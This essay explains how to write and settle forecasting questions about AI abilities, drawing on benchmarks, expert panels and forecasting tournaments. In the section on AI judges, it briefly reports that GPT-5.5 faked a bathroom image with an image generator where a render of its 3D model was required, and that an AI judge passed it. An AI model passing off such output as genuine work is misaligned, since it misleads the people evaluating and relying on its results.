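The most direct way to fix a question that asks whether a work is "good" is to ask about the result of a specified test instead. The question writer names the judges or the method of choosing them, the human works for comparison, the number of works on each side, what the judges have to decide, and the result that counts as a pass. Somebody also has to agree to run the test. Otherwise, even a clairvoyant asked for the result might only be able to say that the test never took place.

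Tests for subjective tasks are often only partly specified. In the panel's description of slow AI progress by 2030, AI can make a three-minute song that people "would blindly judge to be of equal quality" to one released by a major label in 2025. This specifies blind judging and the year of the comparison song, but not who listens or whether that song is a hit or an obscure album track. The fiction experiment described earlier was much closer to a complete design, although it was designed to study readers, not to settle a forecast.

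Full tests are expensive, mainly because of the judges' time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI work with a human expert's without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, about a year of full-time work for one person.

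Judges may still be able to guess the source of a piece of work after its labels are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their judges could have done so, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They left these clues in because removing them would have meant changing the work under review.

### A rate instead of a date

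When a question has a pass mark, a small difference between judges can decide whether the answer is yes or no. If the mark is 50%, a system that wins 49% of comparisons fails and one that wins 51% reaches the milestone. A question writer can avoid this by asking for a rate, such as the share of AI work that judges will find at least as good as a professional's on a given date. Forecasters then predict a number, as they do for test scores, and a forecast that is off by two percentage points counts as nearly right.

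GDPval produces such a rate. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation then rank the human and AI versions.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The AI succeeds if most of them think that its version is at least as good and that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

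| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of work | Research, writing, office documents | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Origin of the tasks | Devised by professionals | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result at launch, late 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

The later GDPval figure, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, comes from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The later Remote Labor Index figure, for Anthropic's Fable 5, comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

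The gap remains when both tests use the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 71% of GDPval comparisons at a high reasoning setting, but succeeded at only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Both numbers measure how often AI's work is as good as a professional's.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, and that AI is generally weaker with images and sound than with text. They also mention that its projects are longer. GDPval's results support this second explanation, because AI won less often on tasks that took people longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among its freelance projects. The AI failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital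 art that would have taken a person hours.

In the early freelance tests, the models also had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. These changes explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but not all of it, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit and software had improved.

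A question about a rate still needs to specify how ties count and which publication will be used to settle it. The 71% for GPT-5.2 consists of 50% wins and 21% ties, so whether it has clearly overtaken the professionals depends on whether the criterion is "better" or "at least as good". The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1%, while the Center put it at 15.8%, so the choice of source would decide a forecast of "at least 16%".

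The tasks can also get easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web may now find out what happened, so it could score higher without being more capable.

### How far judges agree

A single judge's verdict is also unreliable on GDPval, where experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. When OpenAI had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

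Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed much more often, 94.4% of the time at launch, but agreement was easy because almost all the AI work was failing then. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). When evaluators compared two AI versions of a project and could choose either or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on success and failure to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, which would make judges least reliable when AI gets close to the milestone.

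Language models can give verdicts much more cheaply. OpenAI trained one to grade GDPval work, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. Even with agreement that close, errors that all go the same way matter more than occasional disagreements.

The Center for AI Safety found errors of that kind. It built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, then adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

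| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, used for adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it gave the newer models pass rates more than twice as high as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have been rendered from its 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and AI systems are still poor at using 3D software.

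An AI judge may therefore be good enough for a question about which of two models does better work, but not for one about when a success rate will reach 50%. A question writer who still uses an AI judge for the second kind of question should name the judge's exact version and have people check a sample of its verdicts on the newest models.

### A forecast of a panel's verdict

A question writer can name the people who will decide whether a vague term applies, instead of defining the term completely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Panellists who thought this might happen also gave a year.

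The Forecasting Research Institute did supply a definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote to the same results describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard. Panellists will have to settle any borderline case themselves.

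The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority verdict before 2100 and, if it comes, a median year of 2050. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and an even chance only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people, but quoting 2050 alone makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

#### The dispute over the scenario question

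In 2025 the Institute used a panel verdict for AI progress in general. It described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, each with its own standard for creative work:

- With slow progress, AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting.
- With moderate progress, it drafts a 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher of 2025 would release after normal editing.
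- With rapid progress, it writes a novel of the calibre of a Pulitzer or Booker winner, by 2025 standards, then turns it into a film and negotiates the contracts.

The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose 'slow progress,' 'moderate progress,' or 'rapid progress'" as the best match (LEAP is the panel's acronym). In December 2030 the Institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, to choose among the three, and the percentage that picks each will be the answer.

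When the Institute published the results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. Readers objected that the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. A political forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

The same applies to the panel. Suppose an expert is sure that 40% of panellists will choose slow progress, 37% moderate and 23% rapid. This expert thinks rapid progress has no chance of being the most common choice, yet the original report would have counted the answer as giving it a 23% chance. Another expert would also enter 23% for rapid progress if they thought there was a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.

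Critics also complained that some summaries left out the words "most closely". A panellist can choose the rapid scenario as the nearest of the three without believing that AI can write a prize-worthy novel. The Institute accepted the criticism and changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

The original reading has some truth to it, because an expected share of 23% is also the chance that a panellist picked at random will choose the rapid scenario. But few readers would have understood the figure that way, and it isn't the chance that AI progress will be rapid.

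#### What a panel can and can't settle

A question settled by a panel's vote passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant could answer it by counting the votes. The judges can also consider things that no one thought of when writing the question. But forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as AI progress. Someone who expects AI to write a prize-worthy novel in 2029, but thinks experts will be slow to admit it, should forecast a verdict later than 2029.

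The verdict may also depend on who is on the panel by then. The Institute has reduced this problem by publishing the current mix, including 40% computer scientists and 35% policy experts, and promising to recruit a similar group if the panel changes too much. Using 2025 standards should also help, because people might otherwise expect more of a novel once AI can write competent ones.

Another weakness of the scenarios is that each one bundles many abilities. The rapid progress scenario, for example, includes robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. If AI writes the novel but robots can't fix the plumbing, panellists have to decide how much each ability matters, and the final shares won't show how they decided. A separate vote on novels would tell anyone interested in novels more.

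### Several questions in place of one

A question writer can also divide a vague idea into parts and ask about each. Choosing the parts is difficult, but the Institute has a sensible procedure. In its first survey it asked panellists to describe, in their own words, the main cognitive limitations AI would have in 2030. It grouped their answers into seven limitations, including inaccuracy, shallow reasoning and lack of long-term memory. In the next survey it asked what percentage of expert panellists would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation.

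For the history essay, a set might contain these three questions:

- What share of AI essays will get the top grade when examiners mark them blind, mixed in with pupils' essays?
- What share of history teachers in a named poll will agree that AI essays usually deserve high grades?
- What share of AI essays will a named detector flag?

A reader who cares about quality can use the first answer, and a head teacher worried about cheating can use the third. If AI essays earn top grades but the detector flags nearly all of them, separate answers record both facts, while a single ruling on the milestone would leave one out.

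Combining the answers into one number brings back some of the vagueness, because someone has to choose the parts and their weights. The Institute's question about US white-collar jobs uses six occupations to represent them all. Total employment in the six grew by 1.6% in the year to May 2024. But employment of financial managers rose by 4%, while that of software developers fell slightly, so a different six could easily have given a different trend.

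Question sets also take up respondents' time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the Institute's six-question surveys, including the time spent writing explanations. AI Impacts gives each respondent four tasks. At the same pace, five questions per task would make its task section alone take about two and a half hours. Shorter answers would save time, but AI Impacts would probably still have to ask about fewer tasks or accept fewer answers on each.

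### What a tighter question leaves out

All these repairs involve a compromise, because defining success more exactly makes a question easier to settle but may also take it further from what people wanted to know.

Mazeika and colleagues tried judging freelance work with a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They went back to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work, a vaguer standard that better measured what they cared about.

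Exact instructions can also make a task easier than the work it represents. GDPval gives the AI all the information it needs, while a real manager may leave it to find the data and work out what the finished document should look like. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. A forecast about the GDPval score could therefore come true while AI still struggled with the same work under the less complete instructions people normally give. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mean professionals delegating more tasks to AI, not AI taking over their whole jobs.

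Drift matters less when the aim is to compare forecasters, because they all face the same question and a clear result matters more than a perfect definition. It matters much more to a publisher or school that is planning ahead. One way to detect drift is to ask two questions about the same task, one settled by a tight test and the other by a panel's verdict. If AI passes the test but the panel still thinks it can't do the task, the test probably leaves out something important.

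Some questions are better left unsettled. The Institute asked panellists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past inventions, from windshield wipers to agriculture. It told them the question would never be settled because it was "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful reasoning instead.

### The Taylor Swift song as a full question

The survey's song milestone requires that experienced listeners cannot tell an AI song from a new Taylor Swift song. They would recognise a song she had already released, so the test needs songs the judges have never heard. A version with fixed rules could read as follows:

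Will an AI system pass this test by 31 December 2030?

1. The test takes place on the day Taylor Swift releases her first studio album after 1 January 2028. It uses ten songs from the album that were not available before that day.
2. The organiser is the music department of a university that the question names. At least a week before the release, it chooses one AI system and gives it a prompt of up to 200 words.
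3. The system has 48 hours to produce 30 complete songs in Swift's style, with lyrics and vocals. It may learn from her earlier recordings and make any number of drafts, but it has to choose the 30 songs itself.
4. After the prompt, no person writes, selects, edits or mixes any part of the songs.
5. The judges are 100 adults, whom the organiser picks at random from volunteers who can name at least 18 of 20 Swift album tracks from ten-second clips. They hand in their phones before the album comes out.
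6. A program pairs each of Swift's ten songs with the AI song closest to it in tempo and length, using no AI song twice. Every judge hears each pair once, in random order, and must choose the song that is hers.
7. The system passes if no more than 55% of the 1,000 answers are correct.
8. If there is no suitable album by the deadline, or the organiser can't hold the test, the question is void and no forecast receives a score.

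Some of these rules are meant to fix problems in the song test described earlier. Judges must choose one song from each pair. The organiser selects judges for their knowledge of Swift's work rather than their musical education, and matches the pairs to make differences easier to hear.

The rules settle who judges, how many attempts the system gets and how much people may help it, but luck can still affect the result. There are 1,000 answers but only ten pairs, and some pairs will be easier than others. Suppose the chance of a correct answer varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If judges would detect a system's songs half of the time on average, it would still fail about one test in six, and if they would detect them 60% of the time, it would pass about one in six. Using 1,000 judges would barely change this, because they would hear the same ten pairs.

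This is also why only one system takes part. If three systems entered, each with a 60% detection rate and independent results, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. With only one system, though, critics could complain that the organiser chose the wrong one or wrote a poor prompt.

People could also argue about a very low score. If the judges chose correctly only 30% of the time, they would be telling the songs apart quite well but mistaking the AI's for Swift's. That could happen if her new album departed from her usual style and the AI imitated her older songs. The AI would pass under the rules, even though the songs were distinguishable. The rules also don't cover the possibility that Swift uses AI on the album herself.

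The test might never happen, because her record company might sue to stop the imitation of her voice or AI companies might refuse to take part. The test would be easier to arrange with a singer who agreed to cooperate, but if that singer were less famous, there would be fewer recordings to learn from and fewer expert fans, so the forecast would be about a different task. With Swift, forecasters have to estimate the probability that AI passes if the test goes ahead, which may differ from the probability that AI could pass.

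Finally, the judges hear each song only once. A fan who plays a song 50 times may notice things that nobody catches on a first hearing, and someone who takes "experienced listeners" to mean such fans could reject a pass. A pass would also show only that the songs sound like hers, not that they are good. The ban on human help also excludes how musicians such as Telisha Jones work with AI. A second question could allow one producer a week to edit the songs, and comparing the two forecasts would show how much forecasters think that help matters.

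## Choosing, training and combining forecasters

The AI Impacts surveys count every respondent equally, whatever their forecasting record. Most of the evidence that forecasters can do better than a plain average of forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

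### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so that they could measure the effects of training and teamwork separately.

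The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and guard against overconfidence. Team members discussed the questions on a website and learned how to criticise one another constructively. After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are half of theirs.

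| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8% to 9%. This modest gain took little training, since a single session helped for the eight to ten months that each year of the tournament lasted. Training helped people in teams less, and in the last week trained and untrained teams tied.

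Untrained teams scored 17% to 38% better than untrained people working alone. In the first year, their advantage grew from about 5% in a question's first week to 29% in its last, so some of it probably came from sharing news as it arrived. That would not help someone who makes a ten-year forecast and never updates it. Sharing news can't account for the whole advantage, though, because in the second year the teams were already 17% ahead in a question's first week.

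The superforecasters were 32% to 56% better than the trained teams. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those made in the last week by untrained people working alone. But the researchers did not choose the superforecasters at random, so this comparison mixes ability with effort and the benefit of skilled teammates. The superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

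Their success is unlikely to be luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy two years in a row. If luck had put them at the top in the first year, most would have fallen back towards the average in the second. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), based on 743 participants, also found that skill was consistent over time, and that people with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness forecast better.

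### Small and frequent updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from all four years. They measured how often people changed a forecast, by how much, and how often people confirmed it by entering the same number again. Suppose someone gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and later to 9%. That person has confirmed the forecast once and changed it twice, by an average of 28 percentage points.

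The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The least skilled tended to re-enter their first answers or to make rare, large changes.

This is partly a result of the scoring. The organisers scored each person's current forecast every day, so people who kept up with events gained on the later days. But those who updated in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better. Small steps are therefore partly a sign that someone started near the right answer, and telling a poor forecaster to take smaller steps might only slow down the corrections.

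Some evidence suggests that training can change the habit. Members of the project wrote in Scientific American that volunteers randomly chosen for training updated their forecasts more often and in smaller steps, and became more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues found that update size accounted for part of training's effect on accuracy.

How forecasters update their predictions matters for AI dates because it can be observed long before the outcome. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using updating to identify good forecasters on questions that take years to settle, such as those about disruptive technologies. This is hardly possible with the AI Impacts surveys, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander.

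The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed to test whether people who update in small steps also forecast AI better, because its panellists answer repeatedly. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered a question comparing AI's impact by 2040 with that of past inventions. On a scale up to 10, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The Institute won't settle that question, but it will settle others, which it could use for the test.

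### Weighting the answers and pushing them away from 50%

According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight, discounted older forecasts, and then moved the combined probability further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also describes the project's official forecasts as extremized.

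Fairly good evidence supports giving more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate in the past. Atanasov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this weighting made averaged forecasts more accurate than a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes. They also cite findings that a small group with good records can be more accurate than a larger, less selective one. However, one older study found no benefit from weighting.

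Extremizing makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two forecasters would both say 50% without any evidence, and each then finds a separate fact that raises the odds of a milestone to 4 to 1. Each says 80%, and so does their average. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. A common formula makes the same correction:

*p*ᵃ ÷ [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ],

where *p* is the average forecast and *a* is a number above 1 that sets the strength. With *a* = 2, 80% becomes 94% and 20% becomes 6%. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 80% was already right, and the formula would make the group overconfident.

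Mellers and colleagues give no separate figure for how much extremizing helped in the tournament. Extremizing would have made the 2016 AI survey less accurate. In Levermore's grading, the panel's rounded forecast was 10% for 24 tasks, and AI had achieved six of them. With *a* = 2, each 10% becomes 1.2%, and the panel's Brier score on these tasks worsens from 0.21 to 0.24.

Moving the forecasts towards 50% instead, with *a* = 0.5, would have changed each 10% to 25% and improved the score to 0.20. Nobody could have known the best value of *a* in 2016, but the result shows that a correction that worked on geopolitical questions can make forecasts about AI tasks less accurate.

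### From months to years

Most of the tournament's questions were geopolitical, and they stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. Many AI task forecasts, by contrast, look ten years ahead or more.

Even within those few months, forecasts made earlier were less accurate. The superforecasters' error score was more than three times as high in the first week as in the last. When participants gave an answer 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth. The superforecasters' lead over untrained people working alone did not shrink at the longer horizon; it was about 0.1 in both the first and last weeks. But we can't tell from these data how large that lead would be for forecasts made five years ahead.

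The 2022 tournament described earlier has results for forecasts up to three years ahead. Superforecasters, chosen for their records in other contests, were less accurate than AI experts on AI test scores, and the typical member of each group did not beat a simple trend. A good record on elections and treaties may therefore be a poor reason to trust someone's date for a machine-written novel. A record on one-year AI questions would be more relevant, although it might not predict accuracy at ten years either.

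Sarma and colleagues have the same reservation. They say that people who are well calibrated on short, exact questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers compared with superforecasters. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of general AI in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of earlier predictions that had failed. Many of the predictions were informal, so the analysis is better evidence of how people forecast without good methods than of how accurate good methods can be.

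#### Metaculus forecasts about AI

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts with more weight on people who have been right before. Alexander reports a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often something has happened. If it has happened *s* times in *n* chances, the rule gives the next chance a probability of

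(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. The gain on AI questions was 70% of the overall gain, though Alexander describes it as "about half as big".

The smaller gain may mean that AI is harder to forecast. As Alexander says, it could also mean that Metaculus asks harder questions about AI or that its users know less about the subject. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because there are only 56 questions and some of them probably depend on the same advances.

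The count is also from 2023, and it includes questions about what companies would do, such as whether Google would release a language model to developers by a certain month. It is decent evidence that a weighted crowd can beat a crude rule on short-term AI questions, but weak evidence about how well a crowd can predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks.

### Repairing contradictory answers

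AI Impacts asks each respondent for either years or probabilities, so no respondent sees how much their answers to the two questions would conflict. A survey could ask both questions and have respondents resolve any conflict.

Take a hypothetical respondent, Mira, who is dating the top-forty song. Asked when AI will have an even chance of producing one, she says in ten years. Several questions later, she puts the chance within ten years at 27.5%. (These are the median answers of the two halves of the 2016 sample.) The survey software could then do the following:

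1. It shows Mira both answers side by side and explains that they give different probabilities for the same date.
2. It restates them as bets. At 50% she should accept even odds on the song, but at 27.5% she should want at least 2.6 to 1.
3. It asks her for one probability at ten years, and for the reason she changed either answer.
4. It asks her to check that her other dates still fit.

Mira might settle on a 35% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 14. Her reason could be as useful as her numbers. If she had first imagined a human producer helping the system and later imagined it working alone, her answers would have contradicted each other because the question was ambiguous.

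The survey could also average the two answers without asking her, which gives 38.75%. Whatever happens, the average will have a lower squared error than her two answers have on average. If the song is feasible in ten years, the errors are 0.375 for the average and 0.388 for the two answers. If it is not, they are 0.150 and 0.163. Asking her to reconcile her answers is worth her time only if it produces better forecasts than the automatic average. It may not, because she may split the difference or defend whichever number she gave first.

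No published study appears to have tested this with dates for AI tasks. A fair test would assign some respondents to reconcile their answers and average the others' automatically, using questions that resolve within a year or two. It would also need a group that sees only one framing, so that the results can be compared with earlier surveys.

### Starting from a base rate or a trend

The tournament's training encouraged forecasters to start with a comparison group, a set of similar cases with known outcomes. They would work out how often the event happened in that group, then adjust for whatever was special about the new case.

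The 2016 tasks can serve as an example. By February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, AI had achieved ten of the 32 by Levermore's count, which leaves 69% not achieved. If AI kept achieving tasks at the same rate, the share of the remaining tasks still not achieved after another five years would be

0.69^(5 ÷ 6.5) ≈ 0.75.

A forecaster who knew nothing else about one of those tasks would give it a 25% chance of being achieved within five years. Starting estimates based on narrower groups of tasks are quite different.

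| Comparison group | Achieved in 6.5 years | Implied chance in the next five |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10 of 32 | 25% |
| Text and code | 6 of 12 | 41% |
| Games and robots | 1 of 10 | 8% |

For the history essay, text and code is the natural group, and 41% corresponds to odds of about 0.7 to 1. The forecaster then notes that ChatGPT already writes fluent essays, some of which teachers have passed. Suppose the forecaster thinks this evidence is five times as likely if the milestone is less than five years away than if it is not. The odds become 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%.

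For laundry, the starting point is only 8%, and it depends on a single success, the poker program. Laplace's rule partly allows for such a small group by using 2 in 12 instead of 1 in 10, which raises the five-year figure to 13%. Both forecasts still depend on judgement, because someone chose the group and the size of the adjustment. But others can see and dispute those choices, which is hard to do with an unexplained "ten years".

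A forecast based on a sensible base rate can still score badly. One tournament question, opened in September 2011, asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. That doesn't make 20% a mistake, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

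The comparison group is misleading when the remaining cases differ from the finished ones. AI may have achieved the easiest of the 32 tasks first, which would make 25% too high for the rest. If progress has sped up, 25% is too low.

Trends have similar weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The median expert's forecast for the end of 2026, discussed earlier, matched this trend, but a new model had nearly reached the forecast level by May. Such records jump when a new model appears, and an average since 2019 can hide a recent change of pace. On tests scored in percentages, extending a trend eventually overestimates scores, because they can't rise above 100%.

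Subjective tasks often have no trend to extend. A survey team could create one by repeating the same blind test each year with new models and the same human works for comparison, though it would need similar judges each time. Three or four results would give people forecasting the song or the novel a starting point.

### Rewarding forecasts that may never be settled

The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. But it published their scores on leader boards, and they could see quite soon whether they had done well. Someone who predicts that AI will write a bestseller in 2049 gets no such early feedback, and a forecast about a vague task may never be scored.

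Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward careful forecasting within a week, before the outcome is known. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without communicating, and the organiser pays each person according to how well they predict the other group's median. Suppose the first group's median chance of an AI bestseller by 2035 is 40%. A member of the second group who predicted 45% has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who predicted 80% has an error of 0.16.

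The idea is that forecasters who can't coordinate will predict a careful group's conclusion in the most obvious way, by studying the evidence carefully themselves. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, tested it on questions that were eventually answered. Forecasters rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The team also used the method to estimate how many deaths different COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can check directly.

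The test on answerable questions is encouraging, but it covered short-term events on which skilled groups tend to be reasonably accurate. The method doesn't reward forecasters for knowing that the other group is wrong. If Nadia has good reason to think the chance of the bestseller is 80% but expects the others to say 40%, she earns most by answering 40%. A panel can also score well while sharing an error. In 2022, many superforecasters seem not to have noticed a recent jump in AI's mathematics scores. Two groups unaware of the jump would have predicted each other's forecasts accurately while being badly wrong about AI.

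Round numbers create another risk for subjective tasks. Most of the subjective tasks in the 2016 survey had a median date exactly ten years away. If forecasters know this habit, they can guess that others will say "ten years" and earn the reward without thinking about essays or songs. Adding questions that resolve soon would help, because participants would have a reason to consider the evidence if some of their pay depended on the outcomes. It would also help to ask each participant for their own forecast as well as their prediction of the group's, since a large gap between the two would show that they know, or think they know, something the others don't.

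### AI systems as forecasters

An AI model can answer thousands of questions and update every forecast daily, so even moderate accuracy would be useful. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The results below are for advances that came after each model's training data ended.

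| Model | Training data ends | Correct on whether an advance would happen | Median error in its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 52% | 26 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45% | 4 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 53% | 12 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48% | 10 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 53% | 13 months late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49% | 6.5 months late |

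All six models did worse than answering "no" every time, which would have been right 57% of the time. They were much better at choosing which of four methods would produce an advance, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time. Letting GPT-5.4 search material from before its cut-off hardly improved its dates, so missing background information was not its main problem.

The yes-or-no test was demanding, however, because Wu and colleagues created false claims by altering details of real results. A model could understand a field well and still fail to guess which version of a narrow finding would appear. Guessing such details is a different kind of problem from forecasting whether AI will write a good essay.

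The study's design also partly explains the late dates. The date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, within about seven months of GPT-5.4's cut-off, so its forecasts could be years too late but only a few months too early. Wu and colleagues also found that answering every question with the average date of these advances would have beaten every model, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

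One question avoids this problem because its answer was not yet known when the models made their predictions. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This supports the finding that the models predict progress later than it happens, though it is only one question.

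Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. The people were right 73% of the time on whether an advance would happen, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. On choosing the method, the people were right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. For dates, the researchers used a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. The people scored 0.65, equivalent to being off by about four months every time, and GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to about six months.

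The people answered after the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but a half-remembered paper could still have helped. GPT-4o is also a weak model to compare them with by 2026 standards. It dates from 2024 and had the lowest date score of the six models in the main test. Wu and colleagues did not compare people with GPT-5.4, so their result doesn't show whether people still forecast AI progress better than the best models. A fairer comparison would ask people and current models the same questions before the answers are known, as the researchers did for the models with OSWorld, and score both later.
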